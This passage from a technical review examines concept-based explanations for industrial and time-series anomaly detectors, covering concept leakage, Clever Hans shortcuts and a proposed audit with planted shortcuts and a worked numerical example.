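An image-editing model generated the synthetic defects from a list that an expert would supply. Stropeni and colleagues call the first setting unsupervised because it uses no real defects, but someone still has to know which defects to generate. In that setting, adding the concept branch lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.81.

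On MVTec AD, PatchCore, trained only on normal images, reached 0.86 with the same small image network and 0.99 with a larger one. The concept branch came close to the best normal-only result only when it had labelled real defects. With such labels, it scored slightly higher than PatchCore on VisA (0.94 against 0.93) and Real-IAD (0.94 against 0.90).

Synthetic defects worked much better for some products than for others. Models trained only on synthetic defects had an AUROC of 0.99 on hazelnuts but 0.66 on metal nuts, where most real defects produced concept values like those of normal parts. Adding one real example per defect type raised the AUROC for metal nuts to 0.84, and adding three raised it to 0.89, so a factory that has even a few real defects should include them in training.

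Stropeni and colleagues also asked 32 students and researchers to judge predictions and explanations. In 73.5% of responses, people found CONVAD's explanation at least partly helpful and judged the prediction correctly, compared with 60.7% for a detector that gives its explanations in sentences. CONVAD's explanations misled people in 3.1% of responses, compared with 11.7% for that detector. But participants also saw heatmaps with CONVAD, which they didn't with the other detector, so this comparison can't show how much the concepts themselves helped.

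### Concepts with a fixed definition

Some concepts need no labels because a formula determines whether they are present. For time series, Ferfoglia, Saveri and colleagues (2024), in *ECATS*, use formulas of temporal logic, which describe how a signal behaves over time. An example is "the signal stays at or below 28.7 for the first 24 time units". Each formula also has a robustness, a number that is positive if the formula is true and negative if it is false. For this example it is

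$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 24} \bigl(28.7 - x(t)\bigr)$$

If the readings are 20, 25 and 30, the differences are 8.7, 3.7 and −1.3. The robustness is therefore −1.3, which means the formula is false and the signal exceeds the limit by 1.3. Other formulas are true if something happens eventually, or if one condition holds until another begins.

ECATS represents 5,000 such formulas as lists of numbers, and formulas that behave alike on typical signals get similar lists. For each signal, the network computes how much attention to give each formula, and a classifier uses the result to label the signal normal or anomalous. The explanation consists of the formulas with the most attention.

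Ferfoglia and colleagues trained ECATS on labelled normal and anomalous signals, although they suggest it would also suit unlabelled data. On 200 recordings from a train's cruise control, it was 96.5% accurate on average over five runs. A simple condition separates the two classes in this dataset except for seven outliers, so a rule that misclassified only those seven would also be 96.5% accurate. On 2,000 ship routes, ECATS was 100% accurate. They did not compare it with other detectors, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, is lost by building in the concepts.

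Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, use the number of parts as a concept. The user supplies names such as "screw" and "washer", and a pretrained model finds and counts these parts. The detector learns the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each count from normal images. Its counting score is

$$s(x) = \sum_j w_j\, \frac{|c_j - \mu_j|}{\sigma_j}$$

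where $c_j$ is the count in the new image, and the weight $w_j$ is small for counts that vary a lot. Suppose normal bottles have 2 labels, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The weight is then 0.79, and a bottle without labels gets 0.79 × 2/0.3 = 5.2 points. If normal breakfast boxes show 40 flakes of granola with a standard deviation of 20, the weight is 0.20, and a box with 20 flakes gets only 0.2 points.

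This design needs no labelled anomalies, and the user can read each count's contribution directly. Li and colleagues combine it with four branches that compare appearance. On MVTec LOCO, a collection that includes products with missing or extra parts, counting raised the AUROC for such errors from 0.856 to 0.890 and lowered it for surface defects from 0.967 to 0.959. Counting works poorly on bags of small, similar-looking screws and nuts, because the pretrained model can count identical contents differently across photographs.

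*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (Diop and Plantevit, 2026) proposes an autoencoder for numerical tables, DiffInt, whose bottleneck units are sets of ranges. For payments, one unit might stand for "amount between 10 and 200, hour between 8 and 20". DiffInt learns the ranges from normal data without concept labels. On 48 datasets, it had the best average rank among 23 detectors, though it was statistically tied with six others. A detector for tables may therefore lose little accuracy by using readable units, but an expert still has to decide whether the learned ranges mean anything.

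### Does the score pass through the concepts?

A list of concepts can fully explain a score only if nothing else influences it. Several of these designs have another route.

ACE seems to compute the anomaly score from the transformation clusters and predict the concepts as a separate output of the same network, though the notation leaves some doubt. If so, deleting the concept outputs after training, or correcting a predicted concept, would not change any anomaly score. Learning the concepts may still have changed the features that the clusters use, but the predicted concepts would describe the image without explaining its score.

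CONVAD's combined score is

$$s(x) = \max\bigl(\hat{y}_{\text{visual}}(x),\; s_{\text{concept}}(x)\bigr)$$

where $\hat{y}_{\text{visual}}$ is 1 if the visual branch flags the image and 0 otherwise. If the visual branch flags a part to which the concept branch gives a probability of 0.1, the score is 1, and the concepts can't explain it. This rule also gives every image that the visual branch flags the same score, so the detector can no longer rank them. That helps to explain why the combined AUROC was lower than the visual branch's own.

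Stropeni and colleagues report that the concept branch determined the final prediction in 88–91% of cases. These cases include normal images, so the figure doesn't show how often the concepts explain an alarm. In the synthetic-only setting, averaging the two scores instead of taking the maximum gave an AUROC of 0.88, and a learned combination gave 0.90. They kept the maximum despite its lower AUROC because its predictions agreed with the concept branch more often, so the concept list would match more of the decisions.

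In the main description of CONVAD, the concept branch ends with a linear layer that multiplies each concept value by its weight, but the supplement describes a small network with eight units. If that network is nonlinear, a scratch might add 2 points to the score of a clean part and nothing to that of a stained one, and the products of weights and values would only approximate each concept's contribution.

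Like any autoencoder's reconstruction error, DiffInt's score depends directly on the input as well as on the bottleneck. The bottleneck values are also relative, because they always add up to 1. A payment with memberships of 0.9 and 0.1 in two units has the same code, (0.9, 0.1), as one with memberships of 0.0009 and 0.0001, even though the second payment falls outside both units' ranges. Diop and Plantevit therefore advise reading the membership itself to see how well an input fits a unit's ranges.

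ECATS has no parallel branch, but its explanations can differ from what the network used. For one anomalous recording, the most relevant formula was that the signal stays at or below 37.3 for the first 24 time units, which was true of every recording in the dataset. Ferfoglia and colleagues lowered the limit to 28.7 and negated the formula, which made it true for anomalous recordings and false for nearly all normal ones. The new formula is a useful description of the anomaly, but to show that it also explains the network's decision, they would have to change the signal so that the formula becomes false and check whether the output changes.

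In the detector by Li and colleagues, the counting score and the other branch scores are each divided by a high value for normal images and then combined as

$$S = \Bigl(\sum_b \hat{s}_b^{\,6}\Bigr)^{1/6}$$

If one branch gives 2 and another gives 1, the combined score is 2.005, so the strongest branch almost entirely determines it. This makes it easy to tell whether an alarm came from counting. The detector also classifies anomalies by whether they concern the product's composition or its surface, and it did so correctly for 73.8% of them.

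### Concept leakage

Even if the score depends only on the concept outputs, those outputs can carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after, which is called concept leakage. Suppose the "scratched" output is 0.10 for intact parts and 0.20 for discoloured ones. Both values mean "not scratched", but if the score predictor gives this output a weight of 30, discoloured parts score 3 points higher. The explanation would then attribute the increase to a scratch when the actual fault is discolouration.

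Joint training encourages leakage because it adjusts the concept predictor and the score predictor together. Any pattern in the concept values that improves the final score lowers the training error, even if it has nothing to do with the named concept. An analyst can check for this by training a second score predictor separately and swapping it in. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) interprets a large loss of accuracy after such a swap as a sign that the two original parts have adapted to an encoding that only they share. An analyst can also round the concept values to 0 or 1 and measure the AUROC again, although rounding also removes real uncertainty about the concepts.

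Another option is to train the score predictor on the true concept labels, so that it never learns to use the decimals. Stropeni and colleagues tried this with all real defects and got a slightly lower AUROC than with joint training (0.96 compared with 0.97), but slightly more accurate concepts. They chose joint training, but removing one source of leakage seems worth a loss of 0.01.

Their other results neither prove nor rule out leakage. Adding one real example per defect type raised the concept branch's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.85, while the average AUROC for predicting the concepts fell from 0.73 to 0.72. Leakage could have caused this, but so could better predictions of a few decisive concepts.

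Information can also leak in through the labels. When the vision-language model labelled CONVAD's images, its instructions included whether each part was defective and which defect it had. It could therefore use the instructions to mark "hole" as present, even if the hole was barely visible. This affects the test in which Stropeni and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their labelled values. For most products, the AUROC came close to 1 once they corrected most of the concepts, though it fell for transistors and toothbrushes. If the labels already reflect whether a part is defective, part of that gain comes from giving the detector the answer.

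### Anomalies that no concept names

Suppose a part in the first example has a bent corner but no scratch or stain. Its concept values are 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, so it scores −0.5, the same as a typical normal part, and the detector passes it. A finished PatchCore detector might have flagged the bend even if nobody had anticipated it.

Developers can reduce this risk by naming properties of normal products instead of defects. "Straight edges" covers bends, chips and melted corners, including ones nobody has seen yet. Li and colleagues' counts work this way, since any departure from the normal number raises the score. But even a long list of normal properties will miss some defects.

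The other solution is to add a second detector that doesn't use the concepts, like CONVAD's visual branch. When CONVAD was trained on synthetic defects, this branch detected real defects much better than the concept branch did. The explanation should then make clear when an alarm came from the second detector and no named concept accounts for it. Adding detectors can also make detection worse. On MVTec AD, Li and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.991 with only its two patch memories, and 0.784 when they also switched on counting and two branches that compare overall composition.

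### Changing an anomaly until the detector accepts it

Counterfactual explanation needs no concept labels and leaves the detector unchanged. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya et al., 2024) trains a separate generator network to change an anomalous image as little as possible until the detector classifies it as normal. In one experiment, the normal images were red digits of any kind and the digit 1 in any colour. For a green 7, the generator produced a green 1 and a red 7, showing two ways the image could have been normal. A heatmap highlighted only the bar that distinguishes a 7 from a 1 and missed the colour.

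The generator *G* receives an image *x*, a target anomaly score α between 0 and 1, and a number *k* that selects one of several kinds of change. Its training combines five requirements:

- The detector φ should give the new image a score close to α.
- A network trained to recognise generated images should take the new image for a real one.
- If the target is the score that the image already has, the generator should return the image unchanged. Training therefore penalises $\lVert x - G(x, \varphi(x), k) \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute pixel differences.
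- The generator should be able to turn the changed image back into the original.
- Another network should be able to tell from the images before and after the change which *k* produced it.

The last requirement makes the kinds of change distinct, but it doesn't name them or make them meaningful. For a detector that treated ships as normal, the versions differed mainly in the background.

Liznerski and colleagues tested whether the detector could distinguish the changed images from real normal ones. An AUROC near 0.5 means it could not. For their best detector, the AUROC was 0.475 on everyday photographs, 0.502 on traffic signs and 0.556 on coloured digits, so the changes worked on these datasets. On plain digits it was 0.72 or higher, so the detector still scored many changed images as anomalous.

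Liznerski and colleagues then retrained the detector with the changed images in place of the normal ones. Compared with ordinary training, its AUROC on real test images fell from 0.971 to 0.806 for coloured digits and from 0.960 to 0.590 for everyday photographs. The detector can therefore score a changed photograph as normal even when it lacks much of what makes a real photograph normal. They also measured how realistic the changed images were and how easily a network could tell the kinds of change apart, but they didn't test whether people understood the explanations.

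The method did expose a shortcut. A classifier trained to separate the normal digits from anomalies that were all blue had an AUROC of 0.75 on anomalies of every colour, compared with 0.98 for a detector trained with a broad collection of other images as stand-in anomalies. The generator produced sensible normal versions of a blue 0 but not of a cyan 5 or a yellow 8. This suggests the classifier had learned to treat blue as the anomaly, which nobody had specified as a concept in advance.

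The evidence is weaker for normal-only training. Of the three detectors in the study, only Deep SVDD was trained without stand-in anomalies, and its AUROC on everyday photographs was just 0.554. It often gave anomalies low scores, so the generator did not need to change them and sometimes returned almost the same image. Liznerski and colleagues leave subtle defects such as fine scratches to future work.

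Because a counterfactual edits the input, its effect on the score includes every path through the detector. But an inspector can't use it to learn how scratches affect the score unless one of the changes happens to remove a scratch. To connect the two approaches, experts could label the differences between original and counterfactual images in a large sample of pairs, then count how often each labeled change brought an anomalous image's score into the normal range.

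### Choosing between the two approaches

Building the concepts in makes most sense when the relevant properties are few, known and easy to measure. Counts of parts and limits on sensor readings fit well, because their definitions don't depend on what a network has learned. Building the concepts in is also better when inspectors need to correct a wrong concept and see the new score at once, or when a decision has to follow written rules. The developer should have enough labelled examples of real defects to check the concept predictor, and a second detector for anomalies the concepts don't cover.

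Testing afterwards is better when new kinds of anomaly are likely, or when the factory already relies on a detector that works well. It also takes far less labelling. A few dozen to a few hundred examples per concept may be enough for a test, whereas a standard concept bottleneck needs every concept labelled in every training image. Experts can add a concept later without retraining the detector. If they don't know which concepts to test, they can get ideas from counterfactuals, provided the detector is accurate and the anomalies are easy to see.

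A factory can also keep its existing detector for the alarms and use a separate concept model to describe the flagged parts. The description wouldn't show why the detector raised the alarm, but that may not matter to someone who only has to decide whether to repair or scrap the part.

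## Can expert-labelled concepts show what a detector relies on?

An anomaly detector can flag the right inputs for the wrong reasons and still do well on a test set. Researchers call this a shortcut, or a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's gestures. The main reason to audit a detector with expert concepts is to find such shortcuts before conditions change and the detector starts making mistakes.

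### Shortcuts found so far

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, examined three detectors: one that compares an image pixel by pixel with all the normal training images, an autoencoder, and a one-class model that uses features from a pretrained network. They used MVTec AD and MNIST-C, a collection of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption. For both collections they knew which pixels were anomalous, so they could compare each detector's heatmaps with the true anomalies:

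$$\text{Clever Hans score} = \mathrm{AUROC} - \text{overlap}$$

The overlap is a cosine similarity. It is 0 if the heatmap misses the anomaly completely and 1 if it matches exactly.

On bottles, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.950 and a Clever Hans score of 0.691, so the overlap was only about 0.26. One bottle had a large contamination in the middle, but most of the reconstruction error came from fine details near the outer edge. The one-class model had the highest Clever Hans score, 0.760 on toothbrushes, where its AUROC was 0.964.

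A high Clever Hans score doesn't prove that the detector uses a shortcut, because a heatmap that spreads beyond the defect also reduces the overlap. The evidence is strongest for the autoencoder, because its pixel errors add up to the anomaly score. The one-class model's heatmap also depends on the rules for tracing the score back through the network.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts mainly to the structure of the detectors. When images have many pixels, an image's distances to all the training images become similar, so the pixel-comparing detector's score is roughly the squared distance to the average normal image. Anything that varies a lot, such as the wood grain in the earlier example, adds to that distance. An autoencoder can reconstruct a large contamination more easily than the fine pattern of a normal bottle. Adding more images of normal items to the training set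 would not fix either problem.

A later study measured what a shortcut can cost. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested D2Neighbors, which scores an image by its squared pixel distance to the nearest training images. (The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.) They chose five MVTec AD products on which this simple detector did well, and split its score by frequency:

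$$\lVert x - u \rVert^2 = \sum_k \bigl(v_k \cdot (x - u)\bigr)^2$$

Here *u* is a training image, and the directions $v_k$ are wave patterns from coarse to fine. These directions are at right angles, so their contributions add up without double counting. The calculation is the same as for concept directions in PatchCore, but with frequencies instead of concepts. The defects contributed most of the score, but fine patterns in the background also contributed noticeably.

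The researchers then shrank the photographs with different software that smooths out fine detail, keeping the products and defects the same. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found.

| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing | Smoother resizing, with a blur layer added to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
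| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

D2Neighbors missed 26% of defects after the smoother resizing, up from 4%. The resizing removed fine detail that had been adding to every score, so the scores of many defective parts fell below the threshold. Adding a blur layer stopped the detector from using this detail. Together, the two changes are strong evidence that the detector relied on fine detail, much stronger than the frequency analysis alone.

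Pretrained networks can introduce their own shortcuts. The same study built a classifier for COVID-19 in chest X-rays on PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions. Its accuracy was 88.6% when both classes counted equally. But on the X-rays from one of the two sources it was 75.2%, and 40% of the patients without COVID-19 got a positive result. An attribution method for pairs of images showed that COVID-19 X-rays had similar features partly because they had text printed on them. A nearest-neighbour detector that used these features could also react to printed text.

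In other cases the training data cause the shortcut. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2021) introduced FCDD in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*. FCDD is a version of Deep SVDD that outputs a coarse map of the image, in which each entry depends on one region and the entries add up to the anomaly score. They trained it with everyday photographs as the normal class and pictures of horses as anomalies. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a watermark in the lower left corner, and on some of them FCDD's map was highest at the watermark instead of the horse. On others it was highest at bars and fences.

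Liznerski and colleagues show example maps but don't measure how many horses FCDD would miss without the watermark. The experiment also doesn't represent training on normal images alone, because FCDD was trained on horses labelled as anomalies and could learn to associate watermarks with horses. A detector trained only on normal images could still react to a watermark, but only because its training images don't contain any.

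The researchers found all these shortcuts with heatmaps or other attribution methods, without collecting concept examples in advance. An expert preparing a list of concepts might well think of watermarks, but is much less likely to think of the pixel noise left by a resizing program.

### Encoded, sensitive and relied on

The statement "this detector relies on glare" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

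| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The detector encodes glare | A concept classifier recognises glare from the activations of parts it has not seen |
| The anomaly score is sensitive to glare | The score changes when glare changes and everything else stays the same |
| The detector's decisions depend on glare | Changing the glare creates or removes alarms on the kinds of parts that the detector will inspect |

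As earlier examples showed, a detector can encode a concept without using it, and its score can be sensitive to something the bottleneck doesn't encode.

Sensitivity to a concept also doesn't show how often that concept changes a decision. If glare raises the score of a typical part from 1.0 to 1.1 and the threshold is 2.0, the part still passes. The same increase would cause an alarm for a part that scores 1.95. How often glare changes a decision depends on the threshold and on how many parts score just below it. A TCAV score includes neither, so at best it supports the claim about sensitivity.

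*Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) reviews a similar distinction between methods for explaining single neurons. Some methods show the images that activate a neuron most. Others use attribution to find the images for which the neuron contributes most to the output. The two sets can differ. For example, a neuron could respond strongly to rulers in pictures of moles without affecting the output.

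The same choice exists for a concept direction. The concept score described earlier shows how much of the concept the network encodes for an image. Pahde and colleagues also describe a version that replaces each activation with its contribution to the output. For a detector, the analyst could compute these contributions for the anomaly score. The result would better reflect what the detector uses, but attribution methods can be wrong, so the analyst would still have to change the concept and check how the anomaly score responds.

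### Changing the features behind the score

De Santis and colleagues did make such changes, on a large scale. Their sparse autoencoder splits each PatchCore residual *r* into features and a remainder:

$$r = Wh + \epsilon$$

The columns of *W* are 64 feature directions, *h* lists how active each feature is (at most 4 are active at once), and ε is the part of the residual that the features don't capture.

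A multimodal language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then labelled the features, as an expert would in a concept test. For each feature, it received patches where the feature was strong, similar patches where it was absent, and pictures of normal products. It described the feature and chose one of three labels: "anomaly", "distractor" (harmless variation or an image artefact) or "uncertain". On average, it labelled 22 features per product as anomalies and 41 as distractors.

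De Santis and colleagues set the distractors to zero and multiplied the anomaly features by a factor between 1 and 5. They then added ε back, searched again for the nearest stored patch and recomputed the anomaly score. They also tried choosing the features at random, and choosing them with a calibration set of normal and defective images, where a feature counted as an anomaly feature if its AUROC was above 0.5.

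The table shows the average AUROC. The "corrupted" images have artificial noise, blur or changes in brightness and contrast. The last two columns come from RobustAD, a collection that includes photographs taken under different real conditions.

| How features were chosen | 40 products | 40 products, corrupted | RobustAD, 3 products | RobustAD, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.872 | 0.807 | 0.875 | 0.607 |
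| At random | 0.854 | 0.789 | 0.891 | 0.606 |
| By calibration AUROC | 0.881 | 0.819 | 0.891 | 0.564 |
| By the language model's labels | 0.886 | 0.821 | 0.906 | 0.660 |

On the 40 products, random edits made detection worse, so the choice of features mattered. But the calibration method achieved about two-thirds of the improvement without using any descriptions. On RobustAD, random edits achieved about half of the improvement under the original conditions.

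The results are weak evidence that meaningful labels help a detector cope with new conditions. The labels seem most useful under such conditions, where they raised the AUROC by 0.053 while the calibration method lowered it. However, about four-fifths of that gain came from circuit boards, for which the AUROC rose from 0.394, which is worse than guessing, to 0.521, which is about as good as guessing.

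The tests of single features are closer to an audit. De Santis and colleagues suppressed or doubled one feature at a time on every test image. Suppressing "anomaly" features lowered the scores of defective images more than those of normal ones, and doubling them raised the scores of defective images more. Both differences were highly significant across 43 products. For "distractor" features, the effects on normal and defective images did not differ significantly.

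The scores of single images changed much more than the averages did. Suppressing a feature described as an upside-down packet label lowered the score of one defective image by 42%. Suppressing another, described as glossy glare, lowered the score of a normal image of a can by 29%. An inspector would want findings like these from an audit.

But the tests don't show that the descriptions are right. Suppose a feature is active mainly on defective cans because workers photographed them under a different lamp. Suppressing it would lower the scores of defective cans more than those of intact ones, just as suppressing a feature that represents dents would. The label "anomaly" would pass the test even though the feature represents the lighting. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no correct labels for single features to check the descriptions against.

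Better detection doesn't show that the labels are correct either. The researchers repeated the labelling on ten products with two other language models. Any two of the three models agreed on between 68% and 81% of the labels, yet the edits raised the average AUROC with each model's labels.

PatchCore's score was sensitive to the 64 features, but its overall accuracy hardly depended on them, which limits what one can conclude about reliance. When the researchers removed all the features and kept only ε, the AUROC was 0.870, almost the same as the original 0.872. Most of the information needed to separate normal from defective parts was also available in ε, the part of the residual that nobody had described.

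The method learns from both normal and defective images. Its sparse autoencoder was trained on the calibration set, which had a median of 20 images per product, half of them defective, across the 40 products. The researchers also used that set to choose how strongly to amplify the anomaly features.

They repeated the experiment on five products with FRE. Their version of it reconstructs frozen features with a linear autoencoder. Suppressing distractors raised the AUROC by 2.0 percentage points on the original images and lowered it by 0.3 points on corrupted ones. This is the closest published experiment to an audit of an autoencoder, but it is small and again relies on labels from a language model.

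### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have used expert-labelled concepts to test the anomaly score of an autoencoder trained only on normal data and then checked the result against a known cause. The closest studies each do only part of this.

| Study | Model tested | Source of the concepts | Known cause to check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) | Detectors trained on normal images | None, since they used attribution | Yes, the change in resizing |
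| De Santis and colleagues | PatchCore and FRE | A language model | No |
| Pahde and colleagues (2025) | Supervised medical classifiers | Existing and planted artefact labels | Yes, planted artefacts |
| Rafiee Sevyeri and colleagues | A detector trained to predict concepts | Labels supplied with the data | No |

The known cause matters because an explanation can look convincing and still be wrong. If the auditor and the expert both expect a detector to respond to scratches, they will accept a positive result whether or not the method works.

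### How an audit could work

A concept audit of a finished detector could have four steps.

1. **Fix the expectations.** The expert lists the concepts, with the expected and the acceptable change in the anomaly score for each. The analyst fixes the alarm threshold and the parts to test.
2. **Run the concept test.** The analyst checks where the detector encodes each concept and estimates how the score responds to it. This can point to concepts that deserve a closer look, but a concept that fails this step stays on the list.
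3. **Intervene.** The analyst adds each concept to real parts or removes it, makes a harmless control edit for comparison, and runs the whole detector again. The record should include both the scores and the alarms.
4. **Plant a shortcut.** A colleague trains some copies of the detector with a known shortcut and some without. The analyst repeats steps 2 and 3 on all of them without knowing which is which.

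The intervention provides the main evidence. If it is easy, such as a lighting change that takes a minute, the analyst could skip the concept test. The test is more useful when there are many concepts and each edit takes a lot of work.

Planting a shortcut in a classifier is straightforward. Pahde and colleagues, for example, inserted artificial timestamps into medical images of one class. Normal-only training has just one class, so it needs a different method, such as printing a small date stamp on every training image. An autoencoder trained on these images learns to draw the stamp every time, so any image without one has a large reconstruction error where the stamp would be. If the defective test images have no stamp, the detector will flag them for that reason, even if it reconstructs the defects well.

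For the comparison copies, the colleague can print the stamp on a random half of the training images. The stamp is then equally common in images with and without any other feature, and the corner is normal with or without a stamp.

The colleague then has to check that the shortcut exists. Adding a stamp to an unstamped picture should clearly lower the score in the planted copies and barely change it in the comparison copies. Without this check, a negative audit result could mean either that the audit missed the shortcut or that there was no shortcut to find.

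The results estimate the audit's error rates. If the audit finds the stamp in 10 out of 10 planted copies, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, because an audit with that rate would find all 10 about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The comparison copies show how often the audit reports a shortcut that isn't there.

A large black stamp is also easier to find than a slight blur, so the colleague should plant shortcuts of different strengths. Planting a stamp tests only for shortcuts that come from the data. To test for those that come from a detector's structure, the colleague can use a change such as smoother resizing, after measuring how much it affects the scores.

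### A worked example

Suppose an expert wants to know whether a detector for cracked parts reacts to a reflection from a lamp. The analyst photographs intact and cracked parts with and without the reflection. The alarm threshold is 2.0, and the invented mean anomaly scores are:

| | No reflection | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| No crack | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Crack | 2.2 | 3.9 |

The reflection raises the mean score by 1.6 for intact parts and by 1.7 for cracked ones, an average effect of 1.65. The crack raises it by 1.2 without the reflection and by 1.3 with it, an average effect of 1.25. The detector therefore responds to cracks, as it should, but more strongly to the lamp's reflection. An intact part with a reflection scores 2.6 on average, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

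Raising the threshold doesn't help. A threshold of 2.7 would pass the typical intact part with a reflection, but it would also pass the typical cracked part without one.

An ordinary test set could hide the problem. If the factory photographs all its cracked parts under the lamp and all its intact parts elsewhere, the test compares a mean of 3.9 with a mean of 1.0. The detector looks excellent, although more than half of the difference comes from the reflection. TCAV could also miss the problem, since both concepts could score 1.

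The table also shows why removing one concept at a time can mislead. A cracked part with a reflection scores 3.9. Removing the reflection lowers the score to 2.2, and removing the crack lowers it to 2.6, but the alarm remains in both cases. An analyst who tried only these two edits might conclude that neither concept matters, when either one is enough to cause the alarm. To avoid this mistake, the analyst needs the scores for all four combinations of crack and reflection.

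Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, use a measure that suits this situation, the probability of sufficiency. Adapted to an alarm, it is

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\bigl(\text{alarm after adding the concept} \mid \text{no concept and no alarm before}\bigr)$$

Suppose the scores of intact parts without a reflection are normally distributed around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a reflection adds 1.6. Parts that scored between 0.4 and the alarm threshold of 2.0 then trigger an alarm. They make up 88% of the parts that the detector passed before, so the probability of sufficiency is 0.88. For a crack, which adds 1.2, it is 0.65. These probabilities measure how often adding the concept changes the detector's decision, which can't be read from the average effects on the score, 1.65 and 1.25.

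The condition "after adding the concept" refers to an intervention. Comparing parts that happen to have reflections with parts that don't would reintroduce confounders. Bjøru and colleagues therefore include a causal model of how the concepts influence each other and a way to turn a set of concepts into a network input. They demonstrate the framework on classifiers for photographs of faces.

What an edit should include depends on the causal model. If a real crack also dulls the surrounding metal, an analyst who paints in only the crack measures the detector's response to the crack itself, which is only part of the crack's effect. Dulling the metal as well measures the response to cracked parts. The expert has to say which response the audit is about. If the expert isn't sure how the concepts affect each other, Bjøru and colleagues' framework can give a range for the probability instead of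 a single value.

### Why a null result doesn't clear a detector

The detector may still rely on glare even if an audit finds that glare has no effect. The concept test may have used a layer where the gradient vanishes, or the concept set may have covered only one kind of glare. An edit may have been weaker than the glare in the factory, or another concept may have kept the alarm on, as in the worked example.

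The sample may have been too small to detect an effect. Suppose the expert accepts a change of up to 0.1 in either direction. The analyst adds glare to 20 parts, and their scores change by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.30, so the effect isn't significant, but it could be three times as large as the expert accepts.

Showing that an effect is acceptably small requires the whole interval to lie within the accepted range. With the same average and standard deviation, this takes far more parts. About 550 would give an interval from −0.03 to 0.07.

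Even that result concerns only the average. If the changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6, glare raises the scores of about 5% of the parts by more than 1.0, which is the full distance from a typical intact part to the threshold in the worked example. Glare would then cause false alarms on about one part in twenty even though its average effect met the expert's limit, so the analyst should set a separate limit for the share of decisions that change.

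A null result is more convincing if the same audit found planted shortcuts of similar strength. It then supports a limited claim, for example that this kind of glare rarely changes a decision on these parts at this threshold.

### Concepts that nobody listed

An audit covers only the concepts on the expert's list. If the expert tests D2Neighbors for scratches, stains, glare and rulers, every result could be correct and still not show whether the detector relies on fine pixel noise. Adding more concepts helps, but nobody can know when the list is complete.

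*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested heatmaps, concept methods and methods that rank training examples on classifiers that demonstrably relied on artefacts planted in their training data. All three kinds of method were ineffective when the user didn't know which artefact to look for, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps sometimes also pointed to an artefact that the model didn't use. These results from planted artefacts may not apply to every real shortcut, but they are a good reason not to treat clean heatmaps as proof that a detector has no shortcuts.

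Analysts can still search for candidates. To find groups of images that a network handles unusually, Pahde and colleagues compute how much each internal feature contributes to the output for each image, then group images with similar contributions. In a skin cancer classifier, one such group consisted of pictures with rulers. When they grouped the images by their ordinary heatmaps instead, the ruler pictures were scattered across groups, because rulers appear in different places in different pictures.

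No single search found every artefact. The researchers had brightened the chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, and grouping the images revealed this easily, but grouping the network's features did not show it clearly. Some very common artefacts, such as the planted timestamps, didn't stand out as unusual because the network used them for so many images. A search could likewise miss a shortcut in an anomaly detector if the shortcut affects most of the detector's alarms.

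Once a search has found a few images with a suspected artefact, an expert can use them to define a concept. Pahde and colleagues fit a CAV to these first examples, rank all the other images by how strongly they show the concept, and have a person check the highest-ranked ones. The corrected labels give a better CAV, and the process can be repeated. In their tests, CAVs generally found images with artefacts more reliably than the best single neuron. Which layers worked depended on the artefact, and for pacemakers in X-rays only the later ones did.

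The expert also has to judge whether the candidate is a shortcut, because a group of unusual images may reflect a rare but valid sign of disease. If the expert decides it is an artefact, the analyst can add it to the list and test it with an intervention, as with any other concept.

Changing the conditions can reveal a problem that nobody has named as a concept. The analyst can run the same parts through a second camera, another resizing program or a different factory's lighting, and compare the alarms. The rise in D2Neighbors' missed defects from 4% to 26% would have shown that something was wrong even without the frequency analysis. Such a test doesn't identify the cause and covers only the conditions that someone tries. But it needs no concept examples, so it is a sensible first check for any factory about to replace its cameras.
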